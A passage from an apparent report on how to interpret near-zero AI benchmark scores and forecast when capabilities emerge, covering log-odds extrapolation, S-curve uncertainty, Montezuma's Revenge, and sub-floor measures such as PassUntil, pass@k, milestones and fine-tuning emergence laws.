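Another SWE-bench Verified problem describes one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also check the fixes for two other bugs. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug and failed on the others. The description left out information that skill alone would not reliably supply. A system can also lack a tool or a memory, as on ARC-AGI-3, where scores rose sharply once the harness stopped discarding the model's reasoning. In such cases, evaluators can check for a measurement floor by supplying the missing item and running the test again.

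If a system still fails when the tasks are sound and it has enough attempts, a large budget and good tools, it probably lacks a skill. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be an example. McFadyen and colleagues found that its progress on the 32-step company network levelled off before the 100-million-token limit, and they suggest it had hit a floor in capability. Three of the four newer models were still improving at that limit.

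To find out which skill is missing, testers can place the system just past the step where it stalls, or give it a hint about that step. If it then finishes, only that step was holding it back. If it soon stalls again, it lacks several skills or can't keep a long task on track.

### The missing-ingredient argument

Some researchers think certain scores will stay at zero even with larger models and more data, because the systems lack something that this kind of training doesn't provide. François Chollet makes a version of this argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which distinguishes skill at a task from how efficiently a system learns new skills. Developers can produce skill by training on enough examples, but a system that has learned only in this way may do very well on tasks close to its training and still score zero on a new one. Training it on more examples of the old tasks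 would then raise its scores on those tasks without helping it on the new one.

Yann LeCun, another AI researcher, identifies a different gap. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argues that an intelligent system needs an internal model of how the world works so that it can predict the results of its actions and plan. He doubts that a system can acquire such a model by learning to predict text, so he proposes a different design. Both men claim that more of the same training won't give AI these abilities, not that AI can never have them.

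Some evidence from small models supports the idea. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments, models needed at least three layers to handle the longer sums, and ordinary training made no progress on the HAS puzzles until the researchers gave partial credit. In both cases a fairly small change removed the obstacle, so a forecaster who extrapolated from the original setup would have been wrong.

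### Montezuma's Revenge

In 2015, Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results for DQN, a deep reinforcement learning program that learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen and the score. It reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on more than half of the games, but scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge after training for the equivalent of about 38 days of play.

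The player in that game earns no points until they fetch a key, which requires climbing down ladders, crossing a rope and avoiding a rolling skull. DQN explored mainly by pressing random buttons, which almost never gets that far, and without points it had nothing to learn from. Improved versions of DQN scored higher on many other games but still scored zero or close to zero on this one.

Bellemare and colleagues (2016) gave a similar program a bonus for reaching screens it had rarely seen, and the bonus shrank as a screen became familiar. The program explored 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level. In 2018, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI used a different measure of unfamiliarity, and their program passed the average human score without being shown any human play. Go-Explore, published in 2019, saved promising places and returned to them before exploring further. In the terms of *Clean Sheets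 and Checkpoints*, this stopped failures from erasing progress.

Salimans and Chen (2018) came close to running the check for a missing skill. They started training near the end of one recording of a person playing, where the next reward was close, then gradually moved the starting point back. Their program learned to score 74,500 points. The learning method could handle the game's movements and hazards but had lacked a way to reach the first reward.

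The missing-ingredient argument fits this case well. More training of the old kind had helped very little, and progress came from a specific new idea. But the first large improvement came about sixteen months after the DQN paper and kept most of DQN's design. Anyone who concluded in 2015 that deep reinforcement learning could not play such games would have been proved wrong fairly soon.

### How the argument's predictions have fared

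Chollet's view implies that ordinary language models should make little progress on ARC-AGI-1 as they grow, and that a different ingredient should produce a jump. Scores did stay low for years and then jump with o3, which reasons at length before answering. These results fit both predictions well, but they don't support the broader claim that language models are the wrong starting point, because o3 is a language model with further training.

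LeCun's most specific prediction failed. In a January 2022 interview, he said that a system trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023, language models were answering such questions correctly. One example doesn't settle the general claim, and the benchmarks discussed here hardly test whether a system could act competently in the physical world, where LeCun expects the gap to be widest.

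He has also argued that the chance of a correct answer must shrink exponentially as the answer gets longer, because each token carries some risk of an error from which the model can't recover. This is the same pⁿ formula, which doesn't hold when systems notice and repair their mistakes. The weaker claim that uncorrected errors limit long tasks is still plausible.

This view's successes are hard to count because if a score rises after some change in method, supporters can always call that change the missing ingredient. To make a useful prediction, they would have to name the ingredient in advance and state how large a model could become without it while still scoring zero. Even a correct prediction wouldn't give a date, because the timing depends on when somebody finds the ingredient, and a developer may already be testing it.

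### From check to conclusion

The table puts the checks in a sensible order, starting with those that could make the score meaningless.

| Check | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| An expert solves the task with only what the system receives, and submits the answer to the same grader | The grader rejects it, or the expert lacks necessary information | The zero is not evidence about ability |
| Testers read how the runs ended | Many ended in errors, refusals or unreadable answers | Those runs need repeating before anyone counts them as failures |
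| The system makes n independent attempts | At least one valid success | The success rate is above zero |
| The same | All fail | The success rate under these conditions is probably below 3/n |
| Testers raise the token budget tenfold | Successes appear | The old budget was too small |
| Testers change the prompt, tools or harness | Successes appear | The earlier set-up hid the ability |
| Testers train the system briefly on similar tasks | It solves new ones | The ability was hidden or within easy reach |
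| The system starts just past the step where it stalls | It finishes | One missing skill probably explains the zero |
| The same | It soon stalls again | It lacks several skills, or can't sustain a long task |
| Developers train larger models in the same way | Other scores rise and this one doesn't | A missing ingredient becomes more likely |

Testing can't prove that a capability is absent, because testers can always add attempts, tokens or another method. A program that presses random buttons will eventually fetch the key in Montezuma's Revenge if it runs long enough. A claim of absence should therefore name the system, the method and the budget, so that others can check it. For example, testers might report that a particular model, with specified tools and 10 million tokens per attempt, failed 300 independent attempts at a task. That result limits the success rate under those conditions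 to about 1%.

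## Why do forecasts fitted to near-zero scores vary so widely?

We can use a run of failures to estimate an upper limit on one system's success rate, but not to predict when a later system will succeed. To predict the date, forecasters usually fit a curve to scores from two or more points in time and read off when it reaches some level, such as 50%. When the scores are near zero, one extra solved task or a small change in the method can move that date by years.

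### Two scores, many dates

Suppose a system solves 0 of 100 tasks and a year later its successor solves 1 of 100. A straight line through the two scores rises by one percentage point a year, so it reaches 50% after another 49 years.

Since benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve, most analysts would rather draw the line in log-odds, where a score of zero is minus infinity. A common fix is to add a small constant c to both the successes and the failures:

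log-odds = ln((successes + c)/(failures + c))

With c = 0.5, the log-odds is ln(0.5/100.5) = −5.30 in the first year and ln(1.5/99.5) = −4.19 in the second, a gain of 1.11. A score of 50% has a log-odds of zero. At the same pace, the line gets there in another 4.19/1.11 = 3.8 years. Other constants give other dates:

| Constant c | Success rate assumed for 0 of 100 | Log-odds, first year | Log-odds, second year | Gain | Further wait for 50% |
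|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98% | −4.62 | −3.91 | 0.70 | 5.6 years |
| 0.5 | 0.50% | −5.30 | −4.19 | 1.11 | 3.8 years |
| 0.05 | 0.05% | −7.60 | −4.55 | 3.05 | 1.5 years |

The constant is in effect a guess about how good the first system was. Setting c = 1 implies that the success rate roughly doubled during the year. Setting c = 0.05 implies that it rose about twentyfold, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 100, and a line that steep soon reaches 50%. So the worse an analyst assumes the first system was, the earlier the forecast. The wait shrinks towards zero as c does, and approaches the straight line's 49 years as c becomes very large, so an analyst can get any answer in between from the same two scores.

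Chance in the second test matters about as much. The next table keeps c at 0.5 and uses a second system with a 1% chance of solving each task.

| Tasks solved in the second year | Chance of this result | Further wait for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | no date, since the line is flat |
| 1 | 37% | 3.8 years |
| 2 | 18% | 2.3 years |
| 3 | 6% | 1.7 years |

Nothing about the system differs between these rows. Someone who ran the test again the next morning could easily get a different forecast.

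### The standard error near zero

A small change in a success rate p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1−p)) times as much. Multiplying the usual standard error for n attempts, √(p(1−p)/n), by this factor gives

standard error of the log-odds ≈ 1/√(np(1−p))

For 100 attempts, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.2 when p is 50%, 1.0 when p is 1%, and 3.2 when p is 0.1%. The last two figures are rough because the formula is a large-sample approximation. In the example with c = 0.5, the log-odds rose by 1.11 in a year, so an error of 1.0 equals about eleven months of progress. The errors in both years' estimates affect the slope of the line.

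On a chart of ordinary percentages, the same results look more precise near zero. The standard error is 5 percentage points at a success rate of 50%, 1 point at 1%, and 0.3 points at 0.1%. These short error bars correctly show the uncertainty in the score, but a forecaster needs to know the position on the S-curve.

More attempts would help, but the number needed rises steeply as the success rate falls. A tester needs about 2,500 attempts to estimate the log-odds at a 1% success rate as precisely as 100 attempts do at 50%, and about 25,000 at 0.1%. That may be practical for short questions, but hardly for tasks that take an agent hours.

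### When every score is zero

A logistic curve over time has a midpoint, a steepness and a ceiling. Suppose that in three yearly tests of 100 tasks each, every system scores zero. If the ceiling is 100% and the log-odds rises by 1 a year, the midpoint is probably at least 3.9 years after the last test. With an earlier midpoint, three zeros in a row would occur less than one time in twenty. This minimum is 1.2 years if the log-odds rises by 3 a year, and 8.4 years if it rises by 0.5 a year.

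The scores set no limit on how late the midpoint can be. At a rise of 1 a year, three zeros are 99% likely if the midpoint is ten years away and practically certain if it is forty years away. Software that searches for the best fit will therefore keep moving the midpoint later until it reaches a built-in limit.

The steepness and the ceiling are just as uncertain as the midpoint. A steep enough curve could reach its midpoint the day after the last test. And if the success rate had levelled off at just under 1% before the first test, three zeros would still occur about one time in twenty. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it would produce the same data. With only zeros, the midpoint, steepness and ceiling are all close to non-identifiable.

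A Bayesian fit will still produce a date, because it starts from a prior. Suppose two analysts agree that the ceiling is 100% and that the log-odds rises by 1 a year. Before seeing any scores, one thinks the midpoint is equally likely to come at any time in the next 20 years, and the other thinks the same of the next 60. Their median dates are 10 and 30 years away. After the three zeros, the medians are 12.8 and 32.8 years away. The zeros make a midpoint in the next few years unlikely, but the analysts still disagree by 20 years. Running the fit without data would show how much of the date comes from the prior.

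### Early data on other S-curves

A few scores above zero may not narrow a forecast much. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, examined S-curve forecasts of things like epidemics and oil production. They argue that early data reveal how fast a curve is growing but very little about its midpoint or ceiling. As an example, they construct curves that grow exponentially until halfway up and only then slow down. Two of these curves, one levelling off at 1 and the other at 5, are identical until the lower one reaches 0.5, so a forecaster could not tell them apart even with unlimited, noise-free data from before that point.

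If a curve is exactly logistic, three perfect measurements determine it. But that precision comes from assuming the shape, which early data can't confirm. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty". They cite a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that forecast a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021, there had been at least ten times as many.

The main proposed remedy is to add information that doesn't come from the fitted scores, such as the curve's growth rate. One simulation estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve, whose true value was 1, from five noisy points before the midpoint. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. Knowing the growth rate probably helps, but this result is weak evidence for that. The prior for the ceiling was uniform between 0 and 2, so its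 mean was already the correct answer, and an estimate that ignored the data would also have been accurate.

Another example is the Zika epidemic in Brazil in 2015–16. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of its final size settled only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. Forecasters could improve on this by estimating the turning point from the timing of the mosquito season, information that was not in the case counts.

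Benchmark forecasters have one advantage over epidemiologists: they roughly know the ceiling, which is 100% minus the share of faulty tasks. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a rule of thumb from epidemic forecasting that predictions become reliable once a curve passes a third of its ceiling. They trust it only where the ceiling is known independently, and even then the forecaster may need to know whether the curve is symmetric. On a benchmark, a third of the ceiling is a score of about 33%, far above zero.

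### How well benchmark forecasts have done

Ho and colleagues cite Owen (2024) for the finding that language models' scores are especially hard to forecast before the steep part of the S-curve. The standard error explains much of this difficulty. A forecast that next year's score will still be near zero may look very accurate for several years and then miss by 50 points.

Ho and colleagues ran into a related problem when they estimated the difficulty of benchmarks. Few models do well on the newest ones, so most scores lie on the flat part of the curve. The researchers think this makes their method somewhat overestimate how hard these benchmarks are. Their error bars are also much wider for these benchmarks.

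Ho and colleagues fit their model by minimizing squared errors in the raw scores, which makes it plausible that they overestimate a benchmark's difficulty. Suppose the difficulty is 5 units above a model's ability, on a logistic curve with a steepness of 1. The expected score is 0.7%. If the fit puts the difficulty 2 units too high, it predicts 0.1%, an error of only 0.6 percentage points. If it puts the difficulty 2 units too low, it predicts 4.7%, and the squared error is about fifty times as large. The method therefore penalizes underestimates of difficulty much more than overestimates. Ho and colleagues estimate that the ability of leading models rises by 0.55 units a year on their own scale. If they set a benchmark's difficulty one unit too high on that scale, the forecast date for a score of 50% would be almost two years late.

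Forecasts are much better once scores have left the floor. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted a curve linking accuracy Q to training compute C:

−ln(Q) = A/C^α

A and α are constants that differ between benchmarks. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that chance became zero. They predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any model in the fit. Errors averaged 2.0 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

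Krajewski and colleagues got these results by fitting the curve only to models scoring at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores varied more and disturbed the fit. They report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs by task, and that fits below it can be brittle. On LBPP, a programming test where all their models did fairly badly, they lowered the cut-off to 2 points to keep enough data. The average error there was only 1.5 points, but that was 13% of the scores they were predicting, the largest relative error of the twelve benchmarks. When they fitted a more flexible curve, whose floor also has to be estimated, they kept every score above chance on most benchmarks, and this improved the predictions.

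They also fitted the ceiling to the data. On WebQS, a set of factual questions, this gave a ceiling of 51%, which they say is unlikely to be right, since all the scores in the fit were far from perfect. Yet this curve predicted the larger models' scores to within 0.3 points, while the curve with a ceiling of 100% was off by 1.7 points. Good predictions for the next few models are therefore weak evidence about where a curve will level off.

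An older study, *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023), removed the tasks on which every model scored zero, then trained a program on more than 56,000 of the remaining results from BIG-bench. The program explained over 95% of the variation in results it had not seen, and 86% when it had seen no results for that model family on that task. It did almost as well on tasks known for emergence as on the rest. Ye and colleagues suggest that on one such task the program had learned about the jump in scores from other models, or from the same task with a different number of worked examples in the prompt. Neither source would show a jump for a task on which every system scores zero.

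### False starts

The first success after a long run of zeros may not reflect any progress, let alone the start of the steep part. Suppose two models both have a 0.5% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. There is a 24% chance that the first scores zero and the second doesn't. Testing more models also raises the expected top score. If ten such models take the test, there is a 61% chance that at least one of them solves two or more tasks. A forecaster who compares one model's zero with the best score among next year's ten could see a rise from 0% to 2%, and with c = 0.5 would expect 50% in 2.3 years, although no model had improved.

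A single easy task can have a similar effect. If one of the 100 tasks is much easier than the others, the score will rise to 1% when models solve it and may then stay there for a long time. In one of Sandberg and colleagues' simulations, a disease spreads through two groups that make up 10% and 90% of a population. They compare two versions in which the groups differ in immunity and incubation time. Case numbers in the two versions are indistinguishable for 18 days and then diverge sharply. A benchmark's few easy tasks are like the group that falls ill first, and we can infer little about the other tasks from success on them.

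Contamination, where a model has seen test answers during training, raises the score only until the model has answered the leaked questions. If three of 100 answers have leaked, the score may go from 0% to 3% within a year. The log-odds line with c = 0.5 then reaches 50% after another 1.7 years and 90% after less than three, while the actual score stays at 3%.

Repeating the test can help show why a score has risen slightly above zero. A model with a low success rate on many tasks will tend to solve different ones each time. If it solves the same one every time, that task is either easy or leaked, and the forecaster should not assume that scores on the other tasks will rise too. Testing the model on new tasks of the same difficulty would then help show whether the answer had leaked.

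Analysts who let the software choose the ceiling can make the opposite mistake with the same data and forecast scores that are too low. Sandberg and colleagues found that S-curves fitted to early data tend to put the midpoint close to the date of the forecast and the ceiling at about twice the current level. For a benchmark that has just reached 1%, such a fit would put the ceiling at around 2%.

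### ARC-AGI-3 as a test case

Such forecasts can move a lot within a few months, as they did for ARC-AGI-3. In May 2026, the best score was still the 0.50% from March, so a line through the records was flat and gave no date for reaching 50%. On 9 July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. A log-odds line from the March score through that one reaches 50% around October 2026, while a straight line in percentage points reaches it in the first half of 2028. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. A log-odds line from March through this score reaches 50% in mid-August, and one through only the two July scores reaches it on about 1 August.

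The best score on the standard harness passed 50% in early September, with GPT-6 Astra. The log-odds forecast from 9 July was one to two months late, which is good for a forecast based on a score of 7.8%, and the steepest line was about a month early. But ARC-AGI-3 is an easy case to pick in hindsight, because we know its scores rose. In May, the same method would have given the same flat line for a benchmark that then stayed at 0.5% for another ten years.

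## Which finer measurements show progress below the floor?

Near-zero scores are consistent with almost any forecast of when a capability will appear, so forecasters look for measures that are already above zero. They can sample many more attempts, measure the probability a model gives to a known solution, test the parts of a task separately, or train the model briefly on the task. Each method has detected progress that ordinary scores missed, but the successful forecasts mostly concern small models, short tasks and modest increases in training compute.

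### Repeated sampling

A model with a success rate of 0.1% will show nothing in 50 attempts about 95% of the time, but 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, built a method called PassUntil on this. The model keeps attempting a problem, and a program checks every answer, until r attempts have succeeded. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is

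PassUntil score = r/K

They set r to 1 or 2 and gave up after about 100,000 attempts. Easy problems use up few attempts this way, which leaves more for the hard ones.

An estimate based on one or two successes is rough. If r is 1 and the true rate is 0.1%, the average estimate is about 0.7%, because a lucky early success makes the estimate far too high. The alternative formula (r − 1)/(K − 1) is right on average, but it needs at least two successes per problem.

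To turn these rates into a forecast, Hu and colleagues assume that the probability of each token in the right answer rises smoothly with the number of parameters N. Multiplying over the tokens, as in the pⁿ formula, gives

success rate ≈ exp(−c/N^α)

where c and α are positive constants. On this curve, ln(−ln(success rate)) is a straight line against ln(N). A rate of exactly zero still has no place on the line, but a rate of 1 in 50,000 does.

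They trained two series of models, with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used the models with up to 1.5 billion to predict the results of the largest. HumanEval consists of short programming problems, and the other two tests come from BIG-bench.

| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average rate | Forecast problem by problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
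| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

Hu and colleagues emphasize the first result, the best of the four, in which the problem-by-problem forecast missed by only 0.05% of the actual value. On Emoji Movie the same method missed by 19%, which is still impressive for a success rate so low that a single run of a hundred questions would usually record it as zero. But the forecasts didn't extrapolate far, since the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest, or about 2.6 times the training compute if the training text grew in proportion.

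The straight line failed on another group of BIG-bench tasks, which test whether a model can pick up an unnatural pattern from a few examples. On five of the eight tasks, success rates accelerated relative to the line, so a forecast from the smaller models would have predicted success too late. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues prove that a chain of steps can't explain the acceleration, because the hardest step would eventually slow the curve. They suggest that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task and that the fastest-improving one takes over. A curve with two mechanisms fit the data better, but adding parameters usually improves the fit.

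PassUntil also depends on an automatic checker, since nobody could grade 100,000 answers per problem by hand. The checker has to be very strict, because if it accepts one wrong answer in 10,000, it will hide any success rate well below that. Lucky guesses also hide low success rates, so the researchers removed film titles that are common words, such as "It", from Emoji Movie. They don't apply the method to multiple-choice tests, where models can get some answers right by chance.

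### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast that reached much further. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its pass rate on HumanEval, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The formula was

−average of ln(pass rate) = a/C^b

where C is the training compute and a and b are positive constants. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published the chart for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate, and reported that the others did almost as well, except that GPT-4 fell short of the forecast on the easiest group. (Berti and colleagues describe the predictions as using less than 1/10,000 of the compute, but in OpenAI's report that margin belongs to the forecast of the training loss.)

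Because the formula averages logarithms, one problem with a pass rate of zero would make the average infinite. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts, and it left the 15 hardest problems out of the six groups. The thousandfold margin is evidence that low pass rates can follow a predictable curve, but it doesn't show whether they do so on problems that the smaller models never solved.

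### More attempts, or a later model?

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single task with success rate p, it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model's average success rate on a benchmark isn't enough to calculate what share of the tasks it will solve at least once in repeated attempts. Suppose one model solves each of 100 tasks 1% of the time, and another always solves one task and never solves the rest. Both average 1%, but with 100 attempts per task, the first will solve about 63 tasks at least once and the second will still solve only one.

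Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, estimate how success rates are spread across tasks before they extrapolate. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and fit its two parameters to the number of successes on each task. They also give more attempts to the tasks that look hardest, since success rates near zero determine pass@k at large k. The usual approach is to calculate pass@k for small values of k and extend a straight line on logarithmic axes. They object that the points on that line aren't independent, because they all come from the same attempts, and that the line may not be straight until k is large.

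The researchers compared their forecasts with the results of 10,000 attempts per problem. With a budget of 10,000 attempts for the whole dataset, their method followed the true curve much more closely than earlier methods did. The real datasets didn't clearly show how much the extra attempts at hard tasks had contributed. In simulations, the extra attempts helped most when a few very hard tasks were mixed in with many easy ones.

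The method needs some successes. If every attempt at every task fails, the best-fitting beta distribution puts all the success rates as close to zero as possible, and the forecast is zero for any number of attempts. At very large k, the forecast can be too high, because the method assumes that every task has a success rate above zero. This implies that enough attempts will solve everything, including tasks with a broken answer key.

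Kazdan and colleagues forecast what one model will do with more attempts. That matters when millions of people use the model, but it doesn't date the success of a later one. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested forecasts from one model to another. They gave saved copies of the Pythia models 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems, and fitted this curve separately for each number of attempts k:

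−ln(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀/C^α

C is again the training compute, and the other letters are fitted constants. They then hid the results of the more expensive models and tried to predict the most expensive one, with 12 billion parameters. On GSM8K, with 1 or 100 attempts, the forecasts became reliable only once the fit included models with about a hundredth of the target's compute. The error in −ln(pass@k) then levelled off at around 10%. With 10,000 attempts, the fit needed models with about a thirtieth of the compute, and the relative error was larger. (Part of the reason may be that the largest model solves nearly every GSM8K problem with that many attempts, so the quantity being predicted is itself close to zero.)

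Extra attempts did correct one misleading result. The curve fitted to single attempts on GSM8K had an E₀ of about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would raise the score above 14% (e⁻²). With about 100 or more attempts, E₀ fell to roughly zero, removing the ceiling. The 14% ceiling was evidently not a limit on language models in general, since GPT-4 scored 92% on the same test, though OpenAI had included some of GSM8K's training problems in its pretraining.

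### The probability of a known solution

When a model never succeeds, testers can give it the problem together with a correct solution and measure the probability it assigns to each token. This takes one pass through the model and always gives a number above zero. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 90%. The probability of the whole solution is then about 7 in 10 billion. If the model improves to 95% per token, that probability rises about 50,000-fold, to 1 in 28,000, but a few hundred attempts would probably still all fail.

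The probability a model assigns to the reference solution can be far below its success rate, because most problems have many correct solutions and a model that writes its own will rarely reproduce the reference word for word. A model may succeed 30% of the time while assigning the reference a probability of one in a billion. Hu and colleagues point out that even the answer "123" can be produced as one, two or three tokens from GPT-4's vocabulary. If the reference program uses a clumsy method and a better model tends to use an elegant one, the reference becomes less probable as the success rate rises. And if the reference has leaked into the training text, its probability can rise without any gain in ability.

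The remedy is to calibrate the probabilities against measured successes. Hu and colleagues predicted the loss on the reference solution for problems that their small models never solved, then converted it into a success rate using the relationship they had observed on easier problems. This assumes the same relationship holds for hard problems. Calibration is impossible if a model has no successes on any similar problem.

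Schaeffer and colleagues used the probability of reference solutions to forecast the performance of the largest Pythia model. On GSM8K, the constants in their formula stayed stable even when they fit it only to models with about 100,000 times less compute, but on MATH the constants were stable over a factor of only about 100. Despite the stability on GSM8K, the forecasts were no better overall than those from the compute curve.

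Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, take measurements at each token of an expert's solution instead of relying on the probability of the whole solution. For example, they check whether the token is among the model's five most likely choices and how uncertain the model is. They get 80 proxy metrics by averaging these measurements in different ways, such as giving more weight to rare words. A model that can't solve a problem alone may still predict many of the expert's steps once it has seen the earlier ones. The "experts" were stronger language models, and the researchers kept solutions that ended in wrong answers.

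They first ranked 18 models on six difficult reasoning benchmarks, choosing the combination of metrics on four and testing it on the other two. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss on web text. They then tested forecasting on one model, OLMo-3-7B, by fitting curves to the first 80,000 training steps and predicting accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. Across ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the error averaged 2.4 percentage points with the proxy metrics, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute.

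The average combines mixed results. The proxy forecast was the best of the three on five benchmarks and worse than at least one simpler method on the other five. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it missed by 6.9 points, while the compute forecast was almost exactly right. Guessing also scores well above zero on these multiple-choice tests, and it was already possible to fit a curve to the early scores. On the difficult reasoning benchmarks, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the proxy metrics with small errors but did not forecast accuracy. They have therefore shown that there is a quantity that changes smoothly on hard tasks, but not what value it has when models first succeed.

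All these measurements also need a solution to compare with. For an unsolved mathematics problem, nobody has one.

### Milestones and expert help

Phuong and colleagues (2024) used two methods to estimate the Gemini 1.0 models' low success rates on long tasks. In one, they divided a task into milestones, started the agent at each of them, and multiplied the success rates. If an agent passes each of four milestones 10% of the time, the product is 0.01%, or about one success in 10,000 full runs. With 50 runs at each milestone, or 200 shorter runs in all, there is about a 98% chance of at least one success at every milestone.

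To forecast success on the whole task, one can extend the trend in each milestone's success rate and then multiply the projected rates. If all four rates start at 10% and their log-odds rise by 1 a year, they reach 23%, 45% and 69% over the next three years. The estimated success rate on the whole task rises from 0.01% to 0.3%, 4% and 23%. Twenty full runs a year would probably produce no successes in the first two tests, although the milestone rates would already be rising steadily. AISI's step counts on the simulated networks are a rougher version of the same idea.

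Another way to measure progress below the floor is to have a human expert pick the best of N actions the agent proposes. Each choice provides at most log₂(N) bits of information, so a choice among ten counts as about 3.3 bits. If the agent needs eight such choices to finish a task, its estimated success rate without help is (1/10)⁸, or one in 100 million. A forecaster could track how much help successive models need and extrapolate to the point where they need none.

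Højmark and colleagues (2024) tested both estimates on tasks that agents sometimes complete alone, so they could compare the estimates with measured success rates. The milestone estimates were too low on many of the tasks, while the estimates from expert help were too low on all of them and by a larger margin.

The milestone method assumes that every successful run passes through the chosen milestones. An agent that finds another route can finish the task while failing a milestone that the testers thought essential. Agents may also do better from states they reach themselves than from states the testers prepared.

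Højmark and colleagues attribute the larger error in the expert-help method to how it weights each choice. The method divides the estimated success rate by ten each time the expert chooses among ten proposals, which is right only if just one of the ten would have worked. If five would have worked at each of eight steps, the agent's unaided success rate is 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, rather than the method's estimate of one in 100 million. This weighting can also distort the trend. When the share of good proposals rises from one in ten to five in ten, the agent has improved greatly, but the recorded help stays at 3.3 bits per choice as long as the expert keeps choosing.

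Estimates that are too low lead forecasters to expect a capability later than it arrives, which is the more dangerous error if the task is a cyberattack. Testers can reduce the problem by also using the method on an easier task that the agent sometimes completes. If the milestone product is 2% on the easier task and the measured success rate is 10%, they have a rough idea of how far off the product is likely to be on the harder one.

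### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task, often raises a model's score above the floor. The amount of fine-tuning a model needs gives some idea of how close it is to succeeding without any. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) turned this into a forecasting method in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*.

They describe performance with a hinge-shaped curve:

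performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, which falls as models improve. Performance stays at B while L is above E, then rises in a straight line with slope A as L falls below E. The aim is to predict E using only models whose loss is still above it.

The researchers fine-tuned saved copies of OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their tests were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, where a model judges whether sentences are grammatical. Fine-tuning kept the hinge shape but moved the start of the rise towards weaker models. On MMLU and GSM8K, models of different sizes with the same loss shifted by about the same amount, and more examples produced a larger shift. A formula that they call the emergence law describes the pattern:

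E(D) = k·log(D)^α + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results.

Suppose that k = 0.01, α = 2 and C = 1.80, with natural logarithms. With 5,000 fine-tuning examples, the score starts to rise at a loss of 2.53, and with 500 at 2.19. A tester whose best model has a loss of 2.0 can observe both rises. To predict when the score will rise without fine-tuning, the tester extends the curve down to five examples (D = 5). This gives a loss of 1.83, which the model hasn't reached yet.

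The curve has to stop at a handful of examples because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Snell and colleagues set D to the number of solved examples in the prompt, since a model in the usual "few-shot" test sees a few examples without any change to its parameters. Setting D to one, or to twice the number in the prompt, made little difference. The smallest fine-tuning sets, often a few hundred examples, get the most weight in the fit because they are closest to the case being predicted.

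They fitted the law to the 3-billion-parameter copies, nearly all of which were still at chance without fine-tuning, and checked the predictions against the larger models. On all four tests, the predicted start was within 0.1 nats of loss of the true one. Their estimated uncertainty was mostly concentrated near the true start, with a tail towards later starts.

An error of 0.1 nats can represent a lot of training. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues predicted that scores on APPS, a difficult programming test, would start to rise at a loss 0.15 nats lower than that of the largest Llama 2 model. They estimate that reaching that loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, compared with Llama 2's 70 billion. The same reduction in loss takes less additional training at the smaller model sizes of the main experiment. Checking the APPS forecast would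 require training a larger model on the same data as Llama 2.

The researchers tested how early the method works by removing the strongest models from the fit until the predictions missed by more than 0.1 nats. The table gives the largest margin in training compute at which a prediction still succeeded. The calendar time is ln(margin)/ln(yearly growth), for two assumed growth rates in the compute used to train leading models.

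| Test | Margin in training compute | Warning if compute grows fourfold a year | Warning if it doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3x | 13 months | 25 months |
| GSM8K | 3.9x | 12 months | 24 months |
| CoLA | 2.3x | 7 months | 14 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9x | 6 months | 11 months |

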